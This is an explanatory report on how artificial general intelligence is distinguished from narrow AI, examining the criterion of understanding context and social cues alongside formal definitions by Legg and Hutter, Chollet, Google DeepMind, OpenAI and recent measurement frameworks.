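# Defining artificial general intelligence against narrow AI: the criterion of understanding context and social cues

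## What narrow AI, general AI and the social criterion mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do, though definitions vary by author. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, a system for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess, flagging suspicious card payments or finding a route through traffic. How well a system performs is separate from how many different things it can do. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. (A language model is a program trained to predict the next word of a text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one.)

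Many definitions of AGI require, besides breadth, that a general AI understand context, subtext and social cues as people do. This report calls that requirement the social criterion. An AI that met it would grasp what people mean when they don't spell it out, and would respond sensibly to how they feel. The criterion sounds reasonable, and it appears in course advertisements and a US Senate bill. It is also much harder to define than it seems, partly because it combines several abilities that people use together in ordinary conversation.

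### A refusal that never says no

A man asks a colleague whether she is coming to his housewarming on Saturday. She hesitates, then says, "My mother's staying with us all week."

Her reply is literally just news about her mother and doesn't mention the party. He still knows she isn't coming, partly from context, which is whatever outside the words fixes what they mean. He has just invited her, Saturday falls within the week, and both know that people with a visiting parent tend to feel they should stay in. If he had asked why she looked tired, the same sentence would have explained her tiredness instead of declining an invitation.

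Subtext is what a speaker conveys without saying it. Her subtext is "no" and something like "please don't take it badly", since giving a reason is gentler than refusing flatly. A social cue is a signal of what someone feels, wants or intends, such as a facial expression, a tone of voice or a pause like hers. If she had answered at once, with a hopeful look, he might have taken the same words as a request to bring her mother along.

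To get any of this right, he needs what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel, and to predict their behaviour from that. He has to form some idea of what she wants and what she expects him to conclude from her remark.

A machine can interpret some social cues without being general. Engineers could train a program only to sort replies to invitations into acceptances and refusals. It might do this very well and would still be narrow AI. TechTarget's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for business readers, lists similar software for gauging customers' sentiment among the narrow AI in use today. So a definition with a social criterion must mean one of two things. Either a general AI must have social ability in addition to everything else, or real social understanding is so closely tied to the rest of intelligence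 that no narrow system could have it. The second is a substantive claim about minds and would need an argument.

### Weak and strong AI

Narrow and general AI are often confused with "weak" and "strong" AI. The philosopher John Searle distinguished weak AI, in which the computer is a tool for studying the mind, from strong AI, the position that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". Bergmann and Downie (2024) quote that line in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, and point out that strong AI is about consciousness and does not directly concern how a system performs on various tasks.

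The two distinctions are independent. A chess program that had experiences would be strong AI in Searle's sense but still narrow, while a system that could do every office job in the country would be AGI but not strong AI if it had no experiences. Bergmann and Downie attribute the frequent confusion to a common assumption that consciousness is either needed for general intelligence or comes along with it. TechTarget's explainer confuses the distinctions by equating AGI with strong AI and treating "weak or narrow AI" as a single thing.

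The distinction between AGI and strong AI matters here because the social criterion depends heavily on the word "understand". Saying that a system understands the colleague's refusal may mean only that it responds as a tactful person would, for instance by letting the matter drop. It may also mean that the system has a mind that grasps what the colleague meant. Searle argued that the right responses would not establish that a system has a mind. Anyone who uses AGI and strong AI as synonyms will switch between these two meanings without noticing, and will then be unable to say what evidence would show that a system understands.

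### Where the term came from

The earliest known definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no social criterion. Mark Gubrud gave it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. He worried that self-replicating machines and advanced AI would destabilize any military standoff between rough equals. He defined AGI as systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". He added that they need not be conscious or have any other competence "not strictly relevant to their application".

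Under that last clause, social ability counts only if the job requires it. Some of his examples plausibly require it. Piloting an airplane may not, but planning a battle means guessing what the enemy believes and intends, which takes theory of mind.

The term caught on through the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Around 2002 he was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on AI of human-level breadth and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". He thought the title too provocative because, as he said in MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

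Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, also explains why he passed over "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was then using for roughly the same idea. Searle had already given the phrase another meaning, and its opposite, "weak AI", was needlessly insulting to people who built existing systems such as Deep Blue, which played chess well. Goertzel was not wholly satisfied with "general" either, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, so generality is a matter of degree. Anyone who wants to draw a line between narrow and general AI faces the same difficulty, with or without a social criterion.

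### The social criterion in use

The idea that a truly intelligent machine would be good with people is older than the term AGI. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "play office politics, tell a joke" and grease a car, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Minsky was describing what such machines would do, while recent explainers use social understanding to distinguish AGI from existing AI.

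Boyington (2025), in *What is artificial general intelligence?*, written for the online course provider edX, compares present-day AI with AGI in two lists. Present-day AI "uses data and patterns" to "understand" (the scare quotes are Boyington's), whereas AGI "can understand context and nuance". Another list, of what AI would need to become AGI, includes emotional intelligence, which Boyington explains as recognising, interpreting and responding appropriately to people's emotions, conversations and behaviour. Boyington argues that ChatGPT is not AGI because it cannot understand meaning or think for itself as humans do.

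TechTarget bases the contrast between narrow AI and AGI on language. It says that the meaning of what people say depends heavily on context, and that an AGI would have "a level of intuition" that let it cope with this.

Neither explainer offers a way to check whether a chatbot that reads the housewarming reply as a refusal and suggests a gracious response has understood context or has used patterns to "understand" it. Boyington's two lists class the same behaviour as narrow or general AI depending on what one assumes produces it, which is Searle's distinction again. The other contrasts in the lists have not held up well. Boyington says present-day AI cannot transfer knowledge between tasks, but Musser recounts that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly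 trained them to do. TechTarget lists GPT-3 and GPT-4 among its examples of narrow AI, yet the same entry credits them with consistently emulating "general human intelligence". These are introductory pages for a general audience, and it would be unfair to judge them as research papers, but they show how much the distinction between narrow and general AI depends on the word "understand" once a system can hold a conversation on nearly any subject.

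Many definitions of AGI don't include the social criterion. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition quoted alongside Gubrud's in METR's overview *AGI*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. Under these definitions, social ability counts to the extent that the work requires it. Much work does, from selling to nursing, but nobody would have to test for social ability separately. Bergmann and Downie report an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a definition based on economic value overlooks abilities that are hard to price, including emotional intelligence.

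### A definition in a Senate bill

The social criterion came closest to becoming law in December 2017, when Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Edward Markey introduced the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, a bill to set up a federal advisory committee on AI. They seem to have taken most of the bill's definitions from a White House report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

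Both documents define narrow AI as AI for "specific application areas" and give the examples of strategy games, language translation, self-driving cars and image recognition. Their definitions of general AI are nearly the same, describing a "notional future" system that shows "apparently intelligent behavior at least as advanced as a person". The council's earlier definition adds "across the full range of cognitive tasks", while the senators' definition adds "across the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors".

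"Behaviors" is a looser word than "tasks". Someone can mark the outcome of a task as right or wrong, or at least as better or worse, but it is not clear what it would mean for an emotional behavior to be "as advanced as a person". Read literally, the phrase requires a system that displays emotions as an adult does. The senators may well have meant something closer to Boyington's emotional intelligence, which concerns other people's feelings and how to respond to them. TechTarget's feel for context in language is a third requirement, because a system could pick up every hint in an email and still respond badly to a crying child.

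The bill treats understanding context as a mark of general AI, but language translation, one of its examples of narrow AI, also requires some grasp of context. A translator from English into French has to choose between the familiar and the formal word for "you", and the choice depends on the speakers' relationship, which the English sentence often leaves unclear. In 2016 the council could reasonably treat translation as a specialised problem, because it believed that each narrow application needed its own methods and that nobody had managed to generalise from one to the rest. Language models now translate as well as doing many other tasks.

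The wording mattered very little because the Senate bill attached no licence, ban or duty to AGI. The definition only helped to set out what the committee would advise the Secretary of Commerce about, and the committee could revise it. The nineteen voting members were to have expertise in workforce development, ethics, privacy, AI or computer science. The drafters did not ask for psychologists or linguists, who study emotional and social behavior. Congress never passed the bill. LegiScan, which tracks legislation, records that the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on 12 December 2017, and lists it as dead.

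### What such a definition has to settle

Anyone who revived the bill and wanted to apply its definition would have to operationalise it, that is, turn the concept into a procedure that gives a measurable result. To test for understanding of subtext, a researcher might write five hundred exchanges like the one about the housewarming, ask after each whether the guest will come, and count the correct responses. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Its answer key is the list of responses that count as correct, and its human baseline is the scores of a stated group of people on the same items.

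A program could score well on this imaginary benchmark without grasping subtext. If every reply that mentions a relative happens to be a refusal, the program can do well by looking for words like "mother" and "brother". The benchmark would then have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Construct validity is a constant worry in tests of social abilities, because the tester wants to know what the test-taker inferred but can see only the response.

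The procedure also has to test a broad enough range of abilities, which means deciding how broad that range must be and how much of it should be social. Fortune (2026) describes two recent attempts to measure general intelligence by splitting it into separate cognitive domains, one by Google DeepMind and one by a team under Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The comparison with "a person" also needs to be specified. Bergmann and Downie ask of all such definitions, "which tasks? Which people?", and the second question is especially awkward for social ability, since a diplomat, a shy teenager and a newcomer to the country would do very differently at the same party.

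Test designers have to decide how to present people's behaviour, because a written transcript of the housewarming exchange can leave out the pause, which is the only social cue. They also have to decide whose answers count as correct. Most people would agree that the colleague is not coming on Saturday, but they would probably disagree about whether she is sorry, and someone would have to choose which answer the machine should match.

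In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. The AGI Society observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

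## Separating general from narrow AI by breadth and learning

In September 2026, Brockman and Huang could have chosen from several precise definitions of AGI, most of which don't mention social understanding. Those definitions separate narrow from general AI by how many kinds of problem a system can handle, or by how well it learns to handle new ones. Three systems help to compare them: a pocket calculator, a program for the board game Go, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and a current chat model such as GPT-6 Astra. Almost everyone would call the first two narrow, and the definitions differ mainly in how they classify the chat model.

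### Performance across all possible environments

The most ambitious definition is a formula from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". (Shane Legg also suggested the name AGI to Goertzel.) They wanted a measure that would work for a dog, a robot or software, so they could not assume that the agent understands language or has human senses.

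They borrowed their setup from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins were biased, a good agent would eventually notice and change its guess.

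The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent π (pi) is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. The symbol μ (mu) stands for an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, the agent's universal intelligence.

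The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't have equal shares of a finite total. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a polynomial exists that fits all four numbers and gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so Legg and Hutter concluded that a measure of intelligence should reward agents that expect simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal is the least obvious step in the argument, since a preference for simple explanations doesn't by itself show that success in simple environments should count for more.

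A toy version with three environments shows what the weights do. All the numbers are invented, and a real description of Go would be far longer. In the first environment, the agent earns its reward by pressing the same button every time (K = 3, so the weight is 1/8). In the second, it has to add two numbers (K = 7, weight 1/128), and in the third, it plays Go (K = 12, weight 1/4,096). The simple learner in the table, which Legg and Hutter describe, records which actions have earned reward after each observation and picks the best one so far nine times out of ten.

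| Agent | Reward for pressing the button | Reward for adding | Reward for playing Go | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0078 |
| Go program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1125 |
| Chat model | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1204 |

For the chat model, the sum is 0.9 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/128 + 0.3 × 1/4,096. The Go program ranks last, behind even the calculator, because addition takes fewer bits to describe than Go. Legg and Hutter similarly rank the chess computer Deep Blue below the simple learner. They point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas engineers would have had to rework Deep Blue.

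The simple learner comes surprisingly close to matching the chat model, partly because the toy example has so few environments. The full sum includes many simple environments in which the learner would fail, such as one that gives a reward only when the agent alternates between two actions. But simple environments will always make up most of the total, and nobody knows what a real chat model would score.

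### Why nobody can calculate the score

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity (K) in every case, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their definition with that of a random sequence, which is exact and useful even though no finite set of tests can establish that a sequence meets it. For a practical test, they suggest running an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time.

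The other, more serious weakness is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on an idealised computer called the reference machine. This hardly matters for Kolmogorov complexity itself. One machine can simulate another, so switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits. In the formula for Υ, however, K is an exponent, so a change of ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024. If the reference machine had Go built in, so that two bits were enough to call it up, and every other program became ten bits longer, the narrowest system in the toy example would be the most intelligent by this measure: the Go program would score 0.25, the chat model about 0.075 and the simple learner about 0.0001.

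Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem has no limit. They take any behaviour that a computer can carry out and imagine an environment in which any departure from it brings zero reward for ever. Then they choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short description, so that it dominates the sum. The behaviour now scores as close to the maximum as they like, even if it consists of doing nothing. They show similarly that AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on one machine, can come close to the lowest on another. They call Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Hutter himself helped propose, "entirely subjective".

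The machines in these proofs are contrived. Legg and Hutter expected simple, natural machines to rank highly capable agents in much the same order, and they may be right. But someone would have to say which machines are natural, and Leike and Hutter knew of no satisfactory way to do it. The best attempt, by Markus Müller, failed because the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. So the formula is a precise statement of what breadth might mean and explains well why Deep Blue was narrow, but we can't use it to determine whether GPT-6 Astra is general.

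### Learning from little

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to measuring intelligence by counting skills, because developers can give a program almost any skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. He wrote that with unlimited examples, a program that just looks up the most similar situation in its memory could master any video game. Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, who had to learn the game using abilities that serve many other purposes, but in a chess program it is evidence of the programmers' intelligence.

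Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His full formula averages over all the tasks in a chosen range and over the different courses of training that bring the system up to the required skill. In outline, each task contributes:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Value is how much the tester cares about the task, and skill is the level of performance required. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a good solution to the test differs from what was enough during training. It is 0 if a system can pass the test by repeating what worked in training. Priors, also measured from 0 to 1, are the share of the solution that the system had at the start. Experience is the amount of relevant new information the system received during training, relative to the length of the solution. Experience can exceed 1 because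 a slow learner that needs the same lesson many times accumulates more of it.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task of equal value, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 and priors of 0.2. The first needed 0.3 units of experience and the second 4.8. Leaving aside value and skill, each system's score is the generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of its priors and experience. The first scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the second 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 4.8) = 0.1. Both would get the same score on a test of final performance alone.

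The calculator scores zero on this measure because its makers built in the whole solution and it never learns. A finished Go program also scores zero, though the training process that produced it can learn. That process scores poorly because it needs a vast number of practice games to master Go alone. The chat model's score depends heavily on when one starts counting its experience. If its training text counts, it has used far more experience than any person. If counting starts with the trained model, much of what it needs for ordinary tasks is already there as priors, so only unfamiliar tasks test its intelligence.

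For this reason Chollet wanted test tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen, and that relied only on knowledge people are born with. He based this knowledge on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. The tasks may assume that the world contains solid, lasting objects; that some of those objects are agents with goals; that small quantities can be counted and compared; and that things have shapes, distances and directions. They exclude language, learned symbols such as arrows, concepts such as "cat" or "dog", and games people may have practised. Chollet followed these rules in building ARC, a set of visual puzzles. Its latest version, ARC-AGI-3, features in current arguments about whether AGI has arrived.

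Chollet's formula uses Kolmogorov complexity too, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. He offered it as a guide for designing tests and said it was not the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. That doubt seems right, because a retired surgeon who now learns new skills slowly has not lost all the intelligence in what she already knows.

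### Levels of performance and generality

In "Levels of AGI" (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a more practical approach. They placed systems on a grid by performance and generality, regardless of how they work inside. The narrow column covers systems that do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and the general column covers those that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

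There are six levels of performance. Level 0 is "No AI", and Level 1, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a general system is "Competent" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" if it matches the 90th, "Virtuoso" if it matches the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone.

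Morris and colleagues put calculator software at level 0, and classed AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" and the 2023 version of ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI". The ChatGPT rating is out of date, because current models do far better than an unskilled person at many written tasks. Their overall level is harder to determine. A system must reach a level's percentile on most tasks, but, as Scientific American noted in 2024, the paper doesn't specify the tasks or how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one. It also gives no method for measuring human performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later paper by DeepMind researchers, argues that existing efforts miss much of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

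The grid's two dimensions are not fully independent. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". By this definition, a system's generality shrinks as the threshold rises. A chat model that reached expert standard only in programming and mathematics might be general at the level of an unskilled adult but narrow at the level of an expert.

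According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to using only two categories, narrow and general, and propose five degrees of generality based on how many different tasks an agent has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between the two. More categories describe intermediate systems better, but someone still has to decide where each category begins.

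### Definitions for a company and for the law

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which avoids the need for a list of tasks. A calculator and a Go program fail this standard. A chat model that gives an accountant excellent advice also fails if she still has to set up, check and finish the work. To meet the standard in accounting, the model would have to do the job largely on its own and better than she does.

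This is easier to picture than a sum over all environments, but it is still hard to measure. "Most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes one way to settle this, suggested by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" if an employer hires it for a job without knowing it is an AI. Once agents can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, has arrived. But the work people pay for keeps changing, partly because of AI. If software takes over bookkeeping and the price of bookkeeping collapses, even very impressive automation may soon account for little economic value.

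Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that the new company principles he published in April 2026 gave AGI less prominence than the charter had. But the charter's definition remains influential, partly because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft specified consequences for reaching AGI.

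The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition does not compare models with people. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

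Current chat models pass easily, and so would GPT-3, from 2020, whose training took about 3 × 10^23 operations. The calculator fails because it has no training, and a Go program fails however much compute its developers used, because it produces moves instead of language or pictures. The Commission also excludes models that meet both conditions but do only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech. Compute is therefore only a convenient indicator of breadth. A company can look it up in its own records, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, but a more efficient training method could produce an equally general model below the threshold. "General-purpose" in this sense is also a much lower standard than AGI, because a model can be competent at a wide range of tasks and still be worse than most people at all of them.

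### Were language models already general?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that this low standard was also right for AGI. Agüera y Arcas told Musser in 2026 that people had begun to confuse generality with superhuman ability, or even with consciousness. Predicting the next word is a single task, like chess, but it requires knowing grammar and a great deal about the world. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to do an open-ended range of other tasks.

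In the human brain, language and reasoning are largely separate. People who lose their language through brain damage can often still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas accepts this but says that language models have no such clean separation. His claim is thus only about language models, and the evidence for it is the variety of things people have got them to do.

Morris and colleagues called the same generation of models "emerging AGI" in the same year. Both assessments describe the models as general but not yet very good. They differ over whether a system must reach a certain level of performance to be called AGI without a qualifier.

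Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. It would be more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better. Taken literally, people don't meet this standard either. His point about reading is close to Chollet's view that skill gained through enormous experience shows little intelligence. Legg and Hutter would also count slow learning against a system, since it misses rewards while it learns.

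They would reject the part about computing power. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They regard efficiency as a valuable goal for engineers but not as part of the definition of intelligence. Bach's objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that chat models learn like people than against the claim that they can do many different things once they have learned.

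### Whether general intelligence exists at all

Yann LeCun of New York University, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues with his co-authors that human intelligence is itself specialised (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*). If they are right, a machine could match people at everything and still not be general. They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as walking and seeing, and that people call this range of abilities general because they can't perceive what lies outside it. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player ever, but he is good only by comparison with other humans, since writing a program that beats him is not particularly difficult.

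Chollet had made a similar argument in 2019, with better evidence. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, which resembles navigation, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. People are also excellent at fitting flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and unable to do it in four dimensions. If human intelligence were general without limit, performance should not depend so heavily on whether a puzzle resembles something our ancestors did.

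In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every computable environment, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. Goldfeder and colleagues report that Hassabis sees general intelligence as the capacity to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that he thinks human brains have it.

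Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind. Even if a brain could learn anything in principle, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can master only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This reply is fair, and the appeal to unlimited resources also proves less than Hassabis needs. Any laptop can run any program given enough memory and time, but nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. The important word in his definition is "learn", and the two sides dispute how much people can learn in an actual lifetime.

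Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that could learn to outperform people at anything they can do and also learn useful tasks that they cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They defend specialisation with the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Chollet had already pointed out that this average includes problems that would never arise in our universe, so the theorem does not rule out a machine that is good at everything people do.

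Their practical argument is better. A system with limited resources will usually be worse at predicting protein structures if it must also fold laundry. But they acknowledge that a large model can send different tasks to different specialised parts and still look to its users like one general system. They also leave open which tasks count as useful, which is a considerable gap because they reject other definitions for lacking a clear way to measure progress.

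The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further than LeCun. She told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", and she says different abilities can interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but for much the same reasons they are poor at long-term planning.

This dispute matters less to the line between narrow and general AI than its tone suggests. LeCun and his co-authors agree that people can learn an impressive range of tasks, and no Go program comes close. Chollet agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is specialised, but he thinks researchers should compare machines with people because human tasks are the only range they know how to assess. LeCun and his co-authors think the comparison will keep researchers from building systems that are useful in other ways. Someone who defines AGI as the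 ability to do most human cognitive tasks has already accepted a human range of tasks, and can concede that "general" is a slight exaggeration.

### What is lost by leaving people out

Leaving out social ability makes measurement much easier. A game of Go has a winner, and a reward is a number, so nobody has to interpret an indirect remark to score the result. It also allows comparisons across species and cultures. Legg and Hutter's agent needs no language, and Chollet's puzzles don't require knowledge of particular social customs.

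The problem is clearest in Legg and Hutter's formula, which gives less weight to environments that take longer programs to describe. A conversation with a particular person presumably takes a very long program, so its weight is almost zero. An agent could misread every hint people gave it and its score would barely drop. Fletcher and Khan similarly say that a highly general agent in the formal sense need not be viable in a society or an institution. Even if Legg and Hutter replied that they set out to define intelligence rather than social skill, a high score would not show that a system could do most of the cognitive tasks people can do, because many of those tasks involve other people.

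Chollet's measure allows social tasks in principle, since the tester decides which tasks are valuable, but his rules for a fair test exclude almost all of them. The only social knowledge on the Core Knowledge list is that some things have goals, which is enough to see that one dot is chasing another. The reply to the housewarming invitation requires English, some knowledge of how families behave, and experience of how people turn each other down. Test designers cannot remove the need for that background without removing the task. They also cannot easily tell how much of it a chat model has already absorbed from its training text, which contains many polite refusals.

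## How much social ability counts in measures of human-level intelligence

Since October 2025, researchers have published two detailed schemes for measuring general intelligence that include social ability. Both divide general intelligence into ten abilities, test an AI system on each and compare the results with people's. They give social ability such different weight that the same system can look almost complete under one and badly flawed under the other.

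### Theory of mind as two points in a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its measurement of AGI on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of research into patterns in test scores. For example, people who do well on one kind of memory test tend to do well on others, so the theory groups those skills under one broad ability. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

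Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and defined AGI as a total of 100. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
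| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Theory of mind is part of on-the-spot reasoning and is worth 2 points. To earn them, a system must reach what the authors call human level on two benchmarks (87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench). In their sample question, Mary carries a can of Pringles to the supermarket checkout, and the system must say whether she is likely to know that the chips inside are mouldy. GPT-4 got no points for theory of mind and GPT-5 got both.

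Two other social abilities appear under broader headings. Cognitive empathy, or understanding how others feel, is part of common sense, which is also worth 2 points but includes questions about broken bottles and how long bread takes to bake. The empathy example is an easy question about whether people would typically get mad if they found out that someone had burned children for fun. Recognising emotions in faces is part of image captioning, one of five skills that share 4 points for visual perception. Even if all of common sense and visual perception counted as social, adding theory of mind would bring the total to only 8 points. A few social items appear elsewhere, such as picking the angriest voice in a speed test or holding a spoken conversation without interrupting too much. The list has no entry for comforting someone, settling a quarrel or turning down an invitation.

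Social life also depends on abilities that are not usually considered social, such as long-term memory. The examples for long-term memory include remembering the name of a woman the user met yesterday and what they discussed with her. A colleague who forgot every conversation overnight would be hard to work with, however well she guessed what people were thinking. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory, which carries five times as many points as theory of mind.

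Hendrycks and colleagues count the ten broad abilities equally because they preferred not to guess which matter most. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on many other tests, but they doubt that this necessarily holds for AI. This doesn't explain how they divide the points within each ability. Finding the rule behind a pattern gets 4 points because they test it once in words and once in pictures, at 2 points each. They could have done the same for theory of mind, with written and filmed stories.

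In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published scores are well behind current models. GPT-5 scored zero for working out an unstated rule from feedback, a skill that Hendrycks and colleagues relate to the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% on those puzzles in the standard set-up, and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests.

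### Social cognition as a faculty of its own

Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave social ability much more prominence in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026). Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these.

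One framework divides social cognition into social perception (reading social cues), theory of mind and social skills. Social skills mean recognising social norms and acting on them, and include cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. When a man invites a colleague somewhere and she pauses, then mentions her mother, he needs social perception to notice the pause, theory of mind to work out that she is declining, and social skills to say "another time, then" instead of inviting her mother too.

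Deception is an awkward item on this list. Burnell and colleagues note that deception and persuasion could be harmful, but they want to measure what a system can do separately from what it tends to do. Testers observe only what it does, so if a developer has trained a model never to mislead anyone, its refusal to bluff in a negotiation game may look like an inability to bluff. Its honesty could then lower its social cognition score.

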